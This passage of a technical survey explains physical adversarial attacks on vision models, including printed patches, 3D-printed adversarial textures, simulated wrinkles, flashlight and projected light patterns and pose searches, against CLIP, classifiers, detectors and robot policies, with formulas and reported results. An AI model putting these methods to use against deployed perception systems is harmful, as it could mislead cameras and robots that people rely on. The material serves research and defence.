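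The pattern changes as well, because foreshortening squeezes it in only one direction. Suppose the word "DRUM" is 60 pixels wide when it faces the camera, or 15 pixels per letter. Turned by 60 degrees, each letter is 7.5 pixels wide, and at 80 degrees 2.6, but its height stays the same. Vertical stripes that repeat every 6 pixels become too fine to show up in the picture beyond about 70 degrees, because they would repeat in less than 2 pixels. Horizontal stripes keep their spacing and remain visible. At close range, perspective also makes the near edge of a patch look taller than the far edge, by about 19% for a patch 10 cm wide, 50 cm from the camera and turned by 60 degrees.

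Moving the camera further away also shrinks a patch, but equally in both directions. Brown and colleagues prepared their patch for that by varying its size, and they also varied its rotation within the picture. Neither variation prepares the patch for being squeezed in one direction by tilt. Their advice to keep the printed sticker within 20 degrees of vertical applies to rotation in its own plane, like a crooked picture on a wall, not to tilt.

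An attacker can include tilted views when optimising a patch. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, do this approximately for a patch worn on clothing and seen by an infrared camera. They rotate and shear the patch to imitate a change of viewpoint, and bend it to imitate folds in the cloth. A shear slants a pattern without reducing its area, and the changes were mild, so the method probably prepares the patch for modest tilts only. No optimisation can restore detail that the camera doesn't record. A texture that covers the whole object is less affected by tilt, since some of it always faces the camera.

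A moving camera gives the attacker more chances. Iranmanesh and Liu put printed labels in a simulated home, where a robot had to fetch a named object. They had modified the robot so that CLIP could overrule its usual object detector, which doesn't respond to written words. The labels misled the robot in 67.8% of the 59 episodes in which the researchers could attribute a failure to them, although nobody controlled the viewing angle. The robot stores each label in a map of the room, so one legible view can cause an error long after the sticker is out of sight.

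### What each attack needs and what people notice

A pose attack needs access to the object or the camera, and usually a search for each new object. A patch has to be designed, printed and attached, and its printed side must face the camera at a fairly small angle. But a patch like Brown and colleagues' works on many objects, and anyone can download the design and use it without knowing anything about the model. A written word needs no design, but its effect depends on the candidate labels. A note with the word "iPod" is less useful if the list contains only furniture, though it may still favour whichever label is closest in meaning. SCAM always included the written word among the candidate labels, which is the best case for the attacker.

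A patch is usually easy to see, but Brown and colleagues point out that people may take it for art, and that many systems have no person checking their images. They also disguised a patch as a tie-dye peace sign, and it kept much of its effect. Volunteers in Zhang and colleagues' study rated the altered logos as more natural than the other adversarial patches they saw. A handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple is also visible, but it gives a person no reason to think the apple is an iPod.

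Changing an object's pose adds nothing to the scene. People may well notice a stool lying on its side but can easily take it for an accident. Once someone sets it upright, nothing on it shows that it was used in an attack, whereas a sticker remains as evidence until someone removes it.

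## Textures, wrinkles and light across a whole surface

Unlike a sticker, a pattern that covers the whole object always has some part in view. But it has to mislead the model from every side, and a camera in front of a stool sees almost none of the surface that a camera behind it sees. A texture computed for a single view often fails when the camera moves, so attackers who want to cover a whole surface compute one texture over many views at once.

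### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard method for this and called it expectation over transformation. "Expectation" is the mathematical name for an average over random draws. The "transformation" is everything that happens to the texture before the classifier receives a picture of it, such as the object's rotation, its distance from the camera and the light. In the notation used above, the attacker looks for a new texture $\tau'$ that solves

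$$\max_{\tau'}\ \mathbb E_{(\theta,\ell,b)\sim D}\Big[\log p_{y'}(x')-\lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(x')-\mathrm{LAB}(x)\rVert_2\Big]$$

Here $x'=R(S,\tau',\theta,\ell,b)$ is the object with the new texture, $x$ is the same view with the original texture, and $p_{y'}$ is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label $y'$. LAB is a colour space in which equal distances look about equally different to people, so the second term penalises visible changes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

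Nobody can compute the average over all possible views exactly, so the search estimates it from samples:

1. Draw a batch of random poses, distances, lights and background colours.
2. Render the object with the current texture in each of them.
3. Compute how each point of the texture affects the objective in each picture, and average over the batch.
4. Change the texture slightly in the direction that raises the average, then start again with new draws.

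The third step needs derivatives through the renderer, which are easier to get for colours. Once the pose and light are fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of texture points plus a constant, so the whole picture is $x'=M\tau'+c$. The matrix $M$ records which texture points end up in which pixels, and its entries are the derivatives. Athalye and colleagues modified an ordinary renderer to output this information for each pose.

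Suppose one pixel on a stool's seat mixes 70% of one texture point with 30% of its neighbour, and making the pixel one unit brighter would raise the objective by 2. Brightening the first point by one unit then raises the objective by 1.4, and brightening the neighbour by the same amount raises it by 0.6. In a second view, brightening the first point lowers the objective by 1.0. Its average effect across the two views is only 0.2, so the search hardly changes that point and makes larger changes to points that raise the objective in both views.

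Each batch had 40 views. Setting up a new pose was slow, so Athalye and colleagues reused up to 80% of each batch in the next one.

### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, the same conventional classifier that Alcorn and colleagues attacked with poses. They took ten 3D models, including a barrel, a sofa and a taxi, and for each model computed one texture for each of 20 randomly chosen target labels. They tested each of the 200 textures in 100 new random settings. On average, Inception-v3 gave the target label to 83.4% of the pictures and a correct label to 1.1%.

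With the original textures, the classifier got 68.8% of the pictures right, so the random poses and lights alone caused errors in almost a third of them. But it gave only 0.01% of them the randomly chosen target label, so random views can't explain why 83% of the pictures with adversarial textures got that label. A targeted attack is therefore much clearer evidence of a texture's effect than an untargeted one, whose errors could come from the view alone. Success varied a lot between textures, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points.

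Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed two of the objects in colour. Because printed colours differ from the design, they added random colour errors to the transformations. They also added camera noise and further lighting changes. They photographed each printed object 100 times from a wide range of viewpoints.

| Printed object and target | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
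| Turtle, "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception-v3 recognised prints with the original textures every time, with any of ImageNet's five turtle classes counted as correct. The prints with adversarial textures were the first 3D-printed objects shown to mislead a classifier from many sides. However, the experiment covers only two objects and one classifier, whose gradients the attackers could access. The percentages are averages over viewpoints, so a turtle classified as a "rifle" in 82% of photographs may still be recognised as a turtle from a particular camera position.

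A texture that has to work from more viewpoints needs more visible changes. Athalye and colleagues also altered 1,000 flat pictures, which had to fool the classifier only under rotation, rescaling, shifting, noise and changes of brightness. The classifier gave those pictures their target labels 96.4% of the time, and the average colour change per pixel was about a hundredth of that for the 3D objects. An attacker who knows roughly where the camera will be can sample a narrower range of views and probably use a less conspicuous texture.

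### Passing gradients through the renderer

The shortcut with $M$ works only for colours. If the attacker also changes an object's shape, the texture points land in different pixels, so $M$ changes too. Xiao and colleagues solved this for MeshAdv with a differentiable renderer for meshes, which are surfaces made of many small triangles. Like the gradient for a texture, the gradient for a triangle's corner has two factors, one from the classifier and one from the renderer.

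Moving a corner changes the picture mainly through shading, because it tilts the triangles around that corner. A matte triangle's brightness is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the direction it faces and the light, so if that angle goes from 60 to 62 degrees, the triangle becomes 6% darker. Moving a corner can also shift the object's outline. A pixel there jumps from surface colour to background colour, which gives no useful derivative, so the renderer treats the jump as a gradual change when it computes gradients.

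In simplified form, the search minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\log p_{y'}(x')+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{q\in N(i)}\lVert\Delta v_i-\Delta v_q\rVert^2$$

where $\Delta v_i$ is how far corner $i$ has moved and $N(i)$ are its neighbours. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the first minus sign, without which the search would avoid the target label.) If two neighbouring corners both move 2 mm outwards, the penalty between them is zero. If one moves 2 mm out and the other 2 mm in, it is 16. The surface may bulge gently, then, but not become jagged. For textures, Xiao and colleagues penalised differences between neighbouring pixels in the same way.

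Xiao and colleagues started from objects of one plain colour, which a classifier can recognise only by shape. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, the average texture change was only 0.011 for one classifier and 0.013 for the other, about three steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Each texture had to work for only one known camera and one known light. This is probably the main reason MeshAdv succeeded almost every time with hardly visible changes, while the printed turtle needed a bold pattern. They report that optimising over several views at once raised success when the camera moved.

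### Textures that work on unseen classifiers

An attacker often doesn't know which model will process the photograph. In *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for textures that produce a chosen label on models other than the surrogate. Their method, TT3D, doesn't need a ready-made 3D model, because it reconstructs the object as a NeRF from a few photographs and converts the NeRF into a mesh.

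This kind of NeRF stores colour in two parts, a 3D grid of numbers and a small neural network that turns the numbers at any point into a colour. TT3D adjusts the grid and the network, so the colours of nearby points change together, while other methods adjust the colours of the mesh's thousands of points separately. TT3D also shifts the corners of the mesh slightly, averages over random views, contrasts and amounts of blur, and penalises visible changes.

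Huang and colleagues tested 100 objects from 30 ImageNet categories. The table shows the average number of views per object, out of 100 random ones, that received the target label when ResNet-101 was the surrogate. The comparison method is a version of MeshAdv with no limit on colour changes. The last two columns show results for TT3D's objects rendered in MeshLab and Blender, two 3D programs not used in the search.

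| Classifier | Point-by-point colours | TT3D | TT3D in MeshLab | TT3D in Blender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (surrogate) | 99.9% | 89.0% | 60.7% | 83.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.9% | 78.9% | 53.9% | 60.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 3.5% | 89.1% | 51.2% | 60.2% |
| Swin-B | 2.9% | 69.8% | 54.7% | 50.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.4% | 55.8% | 45.8% | 48.2% |
| VGG-19 | 0.8% | 51.5% | 40.0% | 40.3% |

Point-by-point colours nearly always fooled the surrogate, ResNet-101, but rarely fooled other models, which suggests that they exploited peculiarities of ResNet-101. TT3D's success rate was 11 points lower on the surrogate but at least 50 points higher on every other classifier in the table. Transfer was weaker with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, with a success rate of 36.5% on ViT-B/16.

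The attack's success rate against DenseNet-121 fell by 38 points in MeshLab, so the figures don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changing the renderer caused no significant loss. It is still remarkable that about half the views got the attacker's label, since MeshLab's light and shading are different.

Here too, the attack succeeded less often when its changes had to be less visible. Its success rate was mostly above 80% with a weaker penalty on visible changes, and still above 30% on every classifier with a much stronger one. Changing only the shape, while keeping the object natural-looking, almost never produced the target label.

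In a physical test, Huang and colleagues printed 20 objects, ten designed on each surrogate, and filmed them against three backgrounds by walking around them with a phone. Each surrogate gave the target label to 76–92% of the video frames of its own objects. For the objects designed on ResNet-101, ViT-B/16 gave the target label to 38–64% of frames and VGG-16 to 21–31%. The ViT-B/16 range comes from the same ten objects on different backgrounds, so the background matters a good deal even when the texture covers the whole object.

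These victim models are all supervised classifiers. The ViT-B/16 here has the same architecture as one of CLIP's encoders, but it was trained on ImageNet labels rather than captions.

### Detectors, captions and robots

TT3D also tests its objects on two vision-language models. Grounding DINO, a zero-shot detector that draws boxes around objects matching the names it is given, detected the target with a score above 0.5 in 76.94% of cases. BLIP, which writes captions, used the target word in its captions for 97 of 300 pictures (32.33%).

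The lower figure, from BLIP, is arguably the stronger evidence. BLIP has no list of names to choose from, so the word has to come from the picture, although a caption that mentioned both the real object and the target would also have counted as a success. A detector given only the name "stove" doesn't have to choose between "stove" and "bread", as a zero-shot classifier with both labels would. Huang and colleagues don't state whether the correct name was among the detector's options. They also don't report how often it found the target on the unaltered objects, so part of the 76.94% could be false alarms. Both tests used rendered objects on a white background, so they don't show that the printed objects would mislead either model.

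Even so, the caption result suggests that textures computed on label-trained classifiers can also affect models trained with language. This may be because TT3D's textures contain recognisable patterns and don't look like random noise. If a loaf of bread partly looks like a stove, the attack resembles the cue-conflict pictures used to measure shape bias, and a person might see some of the stove too.

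Tex3D and UniTexture, both from 2026, put adversarial textures on objects to disrupt a robot's policy, the model that turns camera images into movements. An attack succeeds if the robot fails at its task. Such failures can't be converted into classification errors, because a robot may recognise a cup and still miss it with its gripper, or mistake the cup for a vase and still pick it up.

### A reconstructed object tested on CLIP

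Zeybey, Ergezer and Nguyen (2024), in *Gaussian Splatting Under Attack*, attacked CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder directly. Gaussian splatting stores a scene as many small coloured blobs, each with its own position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. Software fits the blobs to photographs and can then render the scene from new viewpoints.

The attack has two stages. A segmentation program first marks the object in each photograph with a mask $M$. The search then changes the pixels inside the mask step by step, which can be written as

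$$X_{n+1}=\mathrm{Clip}\Big\{(1-M)\odot X+M\odot\big(X_n+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J)\big)\Big\}$$

where $X$ is the original photograph, $J$ is the loss for the correct label and $\epsilon$ is the step size. It can stop early once $J$ exceeds 20, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a billion for the correct label. In the second stage, Zeybey and colleagues built a Gaussian-splatting scene from the altered photographs and gave CLIP renders of it.

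They used one scene from each of eight CO3D classes, with 41 photographs per scene. About 35 went into the reconstruction and six camera positions were held back for testing. CLIP's accuracy was as follows:

| Pictures | From original photographs | From altered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The photographs themselves | 94.9% | 2.1% |
| Renders from the cameras used for reconstruction | 95.4% | 12.5% |
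| Renders from the held-back cameras | 91.2% | 35.4% |

The attack still worked after reconstruction and, to a lesser extent, after a change of viewpoint. The last row covers fewer than 50 pictures, so it is only a rough estimate. In one scene the mask covered only one of two couches, so CLIP could still recognise the unaltered one. Without that scene, the two accuracies after the attack would have been about 3% and 29%.

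The search treated every photograph separately, so it may have made a point on a suitcase lighter in one picture and darker in the next, which no single coat of paint could match. Gaussian splatting can partly reproduce both changes because a blob's colour may depend on the viewing direction. From a camera used in the reconstruction, the blobs can reproduce much of that photograph's noise, but from a position in between they show a mixture in which some of the changes cancel out. That would explain why CLIP recovered almost 23 points on the held-back cameras, even though these were not far from the others. If a video goes all the way round an object, 41 evenly spaced frames are only about nine degrees apart.

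The threat also differs, because this attacker never touches the object and has to alter the image files before someone else builds a 3D model from them. To make the attack physical, they would have to optimise one fixed texture over all the views, as Athalye and colleagues did, then print and photograph it. Zeybey and colleagues describe the noise as nearly imperceptible, but their formula only keeps colours within the valid range of 0 to 255 and doesn't limit the total change, so the attack isn't pixel-bounded in the sense used earlier.

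### Wrinkles

A surface can also change without new paint, because it creases or because light falls on it differently. Two attacks from 2026 tested such changes on the same four CLIP-type models. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, imitated wrinkles, while Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, added a triangular spot of coloured light. Both adopted the set-up of an earlier lighting study, with photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. These are the models' accuracies on digitally altered photographs:

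| Model | Unaltered | Wrinkles, "random" | Wrinkles, "best" | Triangle of light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 52% | 43% | 29% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 68% | 58% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP g/14 | 98% | 75% | 66% | 36% |
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 53% | 42% | 11% |

At their most effective, the wrinkles lowered accuracy by 54, 40, 32 and 51 points. To create them, Hu and colleagues' program computes an imaginary height $z$ for each position $(u,v)$ in the photograph, as if the photograph were a crumpled sheet. The height is a sum of large, medium and small ripples around randomly placed centres. Each position then takes its colour from a slightly different place:

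$$\hat u=u+\gamma_u\frac{\partial z}{\partial u},\qquad \hat v=v+\gamma_v\frac{\partial z}{\partial v}$$

The shift depends on the slope, so the picture stays in place at the top of a ripple, where the slope is zero, and shifts the most halfway down the side. This makes straight edges wavy. The program also varies the brightness with the height to imitate shading.

A genetic algorithm chooses the number, strength and frequency of the ripples, among other settings. It tries up to 350 versions per photograph and needs only the model's scores. While the model still labels a version correctly, the algorithm rates that version on how far it lowers the correct label's probability and how closely it resembles the original. Once a version fools the model, the algorithm rates it only on resemblance.

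The "random" column presumably shows wrinkles whose settings did not come from the full search. If so, wrinkles caused most of the damage even without that search, which added only 9 to 11 points. Darkness may also have contributed. The base brightness ranges from 40% to 80% of the original, with another 20 to 40% added on the highest parts of the imaginary sheet. At the lowest settings, brightness across the picture is only 40 to 60% of the original. Hu and colleagues tested removing ripples of different sizes but not removing the darkening, so their figures don't isolate the effect of the warp.

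All the results come from photographs warped by software, not from photographs of real creased objects. The warp affects the entire picture, so it bends the wall behind a bus along with the bus, whereas a crumpled shirt leaves its surroundings unchanged. The attack is therefore a better model of a photograph of a creased poster or print than of an object with a creased surface. The wrinkles were also noticeable. GPT-4o rated how natural the pictures looked, and gave an average of 3.65 to the unaltered photographs and between 2.29 and 2.72 to the most effective wrinkled ones.

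### A flashlight and a paper cut-out

Zhao and colleagues' attack uses a coloured triangle described by nine numbers. Two give the centre of a circle, one gives its radius, three give the angles at which the triangle's corners lie on the circle, and three give the triangle's colour. The radius is at most a fifth of the picture's shorter side, so the largest possible triangle covers about 5% of a square picture. In the digital version, the program blends the colour into the photograph at 50% opacity.

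A genetic algorithm minimises

$$\log p_y(x')-H\big(p(x')\big)$$

The first term lowers the correct label's probability, and the entropy $H$ favors designs that spread the model's probability over many labels. Zhao and colleagues used 300 photographs from 30 categories, with 80 candidate labels. On all four models, the triangle lowered accuracy more than the wrinkles or the earlier lighting attack did. The lighting attack had left accuracies between 46% and 84%.

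That doesn't mean that light is more harmful than wrinkles, because the search for light designs was longer, and a longer search finds worse cases. The genetic algorithm ran for up to 200 rounds of 50 designs, or up to about 10,000 designs per photograph, compared with 350 for the wrinkles.

Another of their results is hard to explain. EVA-CLIP's accuracy was 53% when the algorithm minimised only the correct label's probability, and 39% when it minimised the logarithm of that probability. For the other models, the two versions differed by 3 to 13 points. The algorithm picks parents by comparing designs, and a logarithm never changes which of two probabilities is lower, so both versions should do equally well on average if the method works as Zhao and colleagues describe. Either the program does something that the description leaves out, or the results vary considerably from one run to the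 next.

The physical version uses a flashlight, a transparent coloured sheet and a piece of paper with a triangular hole. Zhao and colleagues first measured the sheet's colour through the camera, because a flashlight can't produce every colour that software can. They then filmed an object without the light, searched for a triangle that fooled the model on those frames, cut the hole using a protractor, and filmed the object again with the light on. Each video lasted five to seven seconds, with the phone on a tripod.

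In the flashlight test, success was the share of video frames that the model got wrong, and it was higher for EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP than for OpenAI's CLIP. But in the digital test OpenAI's CLIP did worst, losing 82 points, compared with 68 for OpenCLIP and 62 for EVA-CLIP. A model's resistance to simulated light is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to a real flashlight, at least in this small test.

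One reason may be that blending can darken a surface, while a flashlight can only brighten it. For example, blending a dark blue triangle into a white wall at 50% makes the wall darker. A design that relies on this darkening can't work physically. The real objects also differed from those in the COCO photographs, and testing only a handful of objects can easily change how the models rank.

As in AdvDreamer's filmed test, the frames of one video look much alike, so a high rate mostly shows that the error persisted despite camera noise and small movements of the light. Each rate comes from a single example video, and Zhao and colleagues give no average over a stated number of objects. They also did not film the same objects with a triangle of arbitrary shape and position, which would have shown how much the search contributed. The videos do show that a cheap, removable spot of light can change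 the label that a CLIP-type model gives to a real object.

### Projected light and the position of the camera

A projector can cast a far more detailed pattern than a flashlight behind a paper cut-out. Zhao and colleagues cite two earlier methods, OPAD and SPAA, that project adversarial light onto objects or scenes. The pattern acts like a texture while the projector is on, but it behaves differently from a texture when something moves.

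If only the camera moves, a projected pattern stays on the same points of the object. On a matte surface it acts like paint and looks narrower when viewed at an angle, as a flat patch does. If the object turns, the pattern doesn't turn with it as paint would. On a round stool 30 cm across, a turn of 20 degrees moves the edge of the seat by about 5 cm under the pattern, so a stripe that crossed a leg may miss it. Turning a plain ball changes nothing, because the projector lights whichever side faces it. A projector next to the camera can therefore keep its pattern in view on a turning object, which a sticker can't do.

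The projector also leaves one side dark. Suppose that a ball is lit from far away and the camera stands at an angle $\varphi$ from the direction of the light. The share of the ball's visible width that carries any pattern follows the same rule as the phases of the moon:

$$\frac{1+\cos\varphi}{2}$$

This gives 93% at 30 degrees, 75% at 60 degrees and 50% at a right angle. The pattern is also faint near the edge of the lit area, because a surface turned 60 degrees away from the projector receives half as much light per square centimetre as one facing it.

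An uneven surface adds a further distortion. From the projector's own position, the pattern keeps its shape regardless of what it falls on. From anywhere else, it appears broken wherever the depth changes. If part of a stripe falls on the front edge of a stool and the rest on a surface $d$ behind it, a distant camera sees the two parts displaced by

$$d\sin\varphi$$

With $d=5$ cm and a camera 30 degrees to the side, the gap is 2.5 cm, which is enough to disrupt a fine pattern designed for a camera beside the projector.

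An attacker can account for changes in camera position by using expectation over transformation to optimize the light pattern across many camera positions. They need to know the object's shape and its position relative to the projector, and they have to repeat the calculation if the object or projector moves. A printed texture also depends on the object's shape, but it moves with the object once applied.

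## Pose and texture combined, and how the attacks compare

An attacker who can change an object's texture can usually change its pose too. The attacks described so far search for only one of these, while the other stays fixed or varies at random. How much more damage could an attacker do by choosing both?

### Three searches in one notation

To compare the searches, it helps to score every picture by the correct label's margin, which is its similarity with the correct label minus its similarity with the closest wrong one:

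$$m(\theta,\tau)=\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_y))-\max_{k\neq y}\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)),\qquad x=R(S,\tau,\theta,\ell,b)$$

The model is right only when the margin is positive. At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, a margin of 0.03 means odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the correct label over the highest-scoring wrong label.

Let $\Theta$ be the permitted poses, $\mathcal T$ the permitted textures and $\tau_0$ the original texture. The three problems are then

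$$\begin{aligned}\text{worst pose:}\quad&\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ m(\theta,\tau_0)\\ \text{best texture on average:}\quad&\min_{\tau\in\mathcal T}\ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim D}\big[m(\theta,\tau)\big]\\ \text{worst pair:}\quad&\min_{\theta\in\Theta,\ \tau\in\mathcal T}\ m(\theta,\tau)\end{aligned}$$

AdvDreamer and the other pose attacks address the first problem, and expectation over transformation addresses the second. Both kinds of attack, however, replace the margin with other losses.

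The worst pair is at least as damaging as either change alone, provided that $\mathcal T$ includes the original texture and $D$ draws only poses from $\Theta$. The worst pose with the original texture is one of the pairs, so the third minimum can't be higher than the first. The texture with the lowest average margin has at least one pose in which its margin is no higher than that average. That texture and pose are also a pair, so the third minimum can't be higher than the second either.

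This holds for the true minimum, which no search is sure to find. A search over pairs must adjust six pose values and perhaps hundreds of thousands of colours, so with a limited number of tries it could find a weaker attack than a search over poses alone. An attacker can avoid this by starting from the best pose or texture a simpler search found.

### Three poses and two textures

In this invented example, the numbers are margins for the label "stool":

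| | Upright | Turned | Tipped over | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wood | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.027 |
| Stripes | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.010 |

The model recognises the plain stool in all three poses and the striped stool when it stands upright. But when the stool is both striped and tipped over, the margin falls to −0.03 and the model gives the wrong label.

This can happen even if the two changes don't interact. Each alone lowers the original margin of 0.04 by 0.03, which leaves the label unchanged, but if their effects simply added, together they would lower it by 0.06, more than the original margin. In the table, the combined loss is 0.07, so the stripes lower the margin slightly more on a tipped stool than on an upright one.

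The stripes also have the lower average, so a search for the best average texture would choose them. They still fail on an upright stool, which is how most stools stand. Now suppose a third pattern, dots, has a margin of −0.004 in every pose. The dots fool the model every time, but their average is higher than that of the stripes, so the same search would reject them. An attacker who needs the texture to work from every view would instead solve

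$$\min_{\tau\in\mathcal T}\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta}\ m(\theta,\tau)$$

and choose the dots.

An attacker who controls the pose doesn't need a pattern that works from so many viewpoints. MeshAdv's textures, made for one known camera position, were hardly visible, so controlling the pose may make a texture less conspicuous as well as more effective.

### No direct test of the pair

Searches of preprints found no study that optimises pose and texture together against a zero-shot classifier. One may exist elsewhere, but the joint effect is still largely unmeasured.

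Recent texture attacks take the pose as given. *UniTexture* reads the object's position and rotation from each recorded frame and looks for one texture that works across a set of robot tasks. *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) describes UNDREAM, which connects a photorealistic game engine to a differentiable renderer. The user sets the camera, the weather and the object's path, and the program searches for a texture. In the paper's example, only the parts of the object that the camera could see changed much, so the texture depends on the views the user chose. *VIPA* (2026) optimises a projector's light pattern over a set of camera viewpoints and a set of classifiers, but it doesn't let the attacker choose the worst viewpoint either.

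Such a renderer could support a joint search that alternates between looking for a pose that makes the model more likely to fail with the current texture and adjusting the texture to make failure more likely at that pose. To show what the combination adds, an experiment would need four versions of each object: unchanged, with only the pose searched, with only the texture searched, and with both searched. All four would need the same candidate labels, and the searches would need the same number of tries.

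Tests that vary several factors at random are the closest substitute for adversarial tests of pose and texture together. Abbas and Deny's product rule predicts how two changes combine, but they tested it only for rotation and size, and it may not extend to texture.

Ibrahim and colleagues went further and rendered about 3.1 million images in which two factors vary and 2.7 million in which all five do. The factors are pose, position, size, background and lighting colour, so texture is missing here too. Their zero-shot CLIP scores cover only one factor at a time. One of their training experiments suggests that pose is hard to study in isolation. Models trained on images in which one other factor varied improved relatively little on rotated objects, but when all the factors varied, accuracy improved more on rotated objects than under any other change. Rotation had also caused the largest losses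 before this training, so it left the most room for improvement.

### Views that resist a texture

Work on car camouflage gives a better idea of what an attacker could gain by also choosing the pose. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) mapped the camera angles from which detectors still found cars painted with adversarial patterns. Three earlier methods, which all optimised the average over views, failed at similar angles. Lou and colleagues attribute this to the car's shape and its uncamouflaged parts. An attacker who could choose how the car faces the camera could avoid those angles without improving the paint.

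Part of the problem is that the same texture has to work from several viewing angles. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports that different angles often require conflicting changes to the texture, and that simply merging these changes weakens the attack.

Lou and colleagues' remedy is to spend more of the search on difficult views. Their program divides the possible camera positions and lighting conditions into bins and keeps a difficulty score $s_i$ for each one. Whenever it samples a bin, it updates the score and then uses all the scores to decide what to sample next:

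$$s_i\leftarrow 0.5\,s_i+0.5\,\mathcal L_i,\qquad P(i)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

$\mathcal L_i$ is the detector's current confidence that a car is present, so a high score means the camouflage is still failing in bin $i$. For example, if three bins had scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the program would sample them 23%, 26% and 51% of the time.

Average precision, the measure of success, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both how many cars a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. Across six detectors, the mean score was 0.613 for the ordinary car, 0.097 for camouflage from equal sampling and 0.068 for camouflage from the difficulty-based method. On photographs of a toy car with printed stickers, the full method reduced the score of YOLO-V3, the detector used in the search, from 0.913 to 0.284.

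The method optimises something between the average and the worst case, although Lou and colleagues present it as an efficient way to optimise the worst case. If each score is a confidence between 0 and 1, the program samples the hardest bin at most 2.7 times as often as the easiest. The results are also averages over views, so they don't measure how well the camouflage works from the least favourable angle.

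GLIP, one of the models tested, is related to zero-shot classifiers because it finds objects by matching parts of a picture to written names. Camouflage designed for YOLO-V3 lowered GLIP's average precision from 0.939 to 0.675, while YOLO-V3's own score on the same test fell from 0.525 to 0.023. The camouflage therefore has some effect on a model that uses text, but much less than on the model it was designed for.

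### Surfaces that change with the viewing angle

A texture would not have to compromise between views if it could look different from each one. The attacker could then choose the best pattern separately for every pose, which is never worse on average than using one pattern throughout:

$$\mathbb E_{\theta}\Big[\min_{\tau}m(\theta,\tau)\Big]\ \le\ \min_{\tau}\ \mathbb E_{\theta}\big[m(\theta,\tau)\big]$$

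In the stool example, such a surface would show dots when the stool is upright and stripes in the other two poses. The average margin would be about −0.015, lower than for either pattern alone, and the model would be wrong in all three poses.

Gaussian splatting makes this possible on a computer because each blob's colour can depend on the viewing direction. Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this property in *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* for an attack called CLOAK. They rendered a car from 210 camera angles, with its normal paint in 110 views, a road texture in 80 overhead views and a stop sign in 20 views from behind. They built a splatting scene from these pictures. The car looked normal from the ground but blended into the road from above.

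The detector YOLOv8 found the car in 80 of the 110 normal views and missed it in 78 of the 80 overhead ones. The angle may explain some of the overhead misses, since YOLOv8 also missed the car in 30 normal views, and Hull and colleagues don't report how often it found the car from above with its ordinary paint. They also chose the road texture by hand, so the result shows more about the effect of hiding a pattern in certain views than about the effect of an adversarial search.

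A second attack, DAGGER, changed the blobs' colours using gradients from another detector, Faster R-CNN. After 11 steps, Faster R-CNN labelled the car a person with more than 70% confidence. Both attacks were purely digital, and neither targeted a zero-shot classifier.

Ordinary paint can't reproduce these effects, which was a problem in Lou and colleagues' earlier work. *R-PGA* separates the surface's own colour from the light falling on it and optimises only the colour. This makes the texture printable and also strengthens the attack, lowering the average precision of the six detectors from 0.126 to 0.068. Real materials can change colour with the viewing angle to some extent. A lenticular print, for instance, shows different pictures from different sides through a ridged plastic sheet, but the attacker would have to manufacture it for a particular object and set of angles.

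### A flat patch against a textured object

In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared a flat patch with a texture around a whole object. They attacked a policy that uses a wrist camera to steer a simulated robot gripper towards a can of tomato soup. The texture covered a mustard bottle, and the patch covered the top face of a thin block. They optimised both with the same program under the same conditions.

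The evaluation used 500 episodes for each range of viewing angles, always from starting positions where the policy could normally complete its task. The targeted attack succeeded if the robot went to the attacker's object, and the untargeted attack succeeded if the robot failed to reach the can.

| Viewing angle | Patch, targeted | Object, targeted | Patch, untargeted | Object, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
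| 0–10° | 73.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| 20–30° | 54.8% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 77.0% |
| 40–50° | 31.0% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 70.0% |
| 60–70° | 15.0% | 40.0% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| 70–90° | 10.6% | 34.2% | 44.2% | 56.6% |
| Average of all eight ranges | 39.9% | 57.9% | 60.6% | 69.2% |

When the patch faced the camera, it worked almost as well as the object. Beyond 60 degrees, the object's targeted success was more than twice the patch's, but their untargeted success differed by only 6 to 12 points. Making the robot miss the can is evidently easier than steering it to a particular place.

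Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to the patch's shrinking visible area, but the targeted success rate fell faster than the area did. A patch keeps 71% of its visible area at 45 degrees, while the success rate at 40 to 50 degrees was only 42% of its value near 0 degrees. The pattern looks squeezed sideways at an angle, which probably contributed. Visible area can't explain everything, because the object also lost more than half its effectiveness at steep angles even though part of its texture always faced the camera. The angle is presumably the one at the start of an episode, since the camera moves with the robot.

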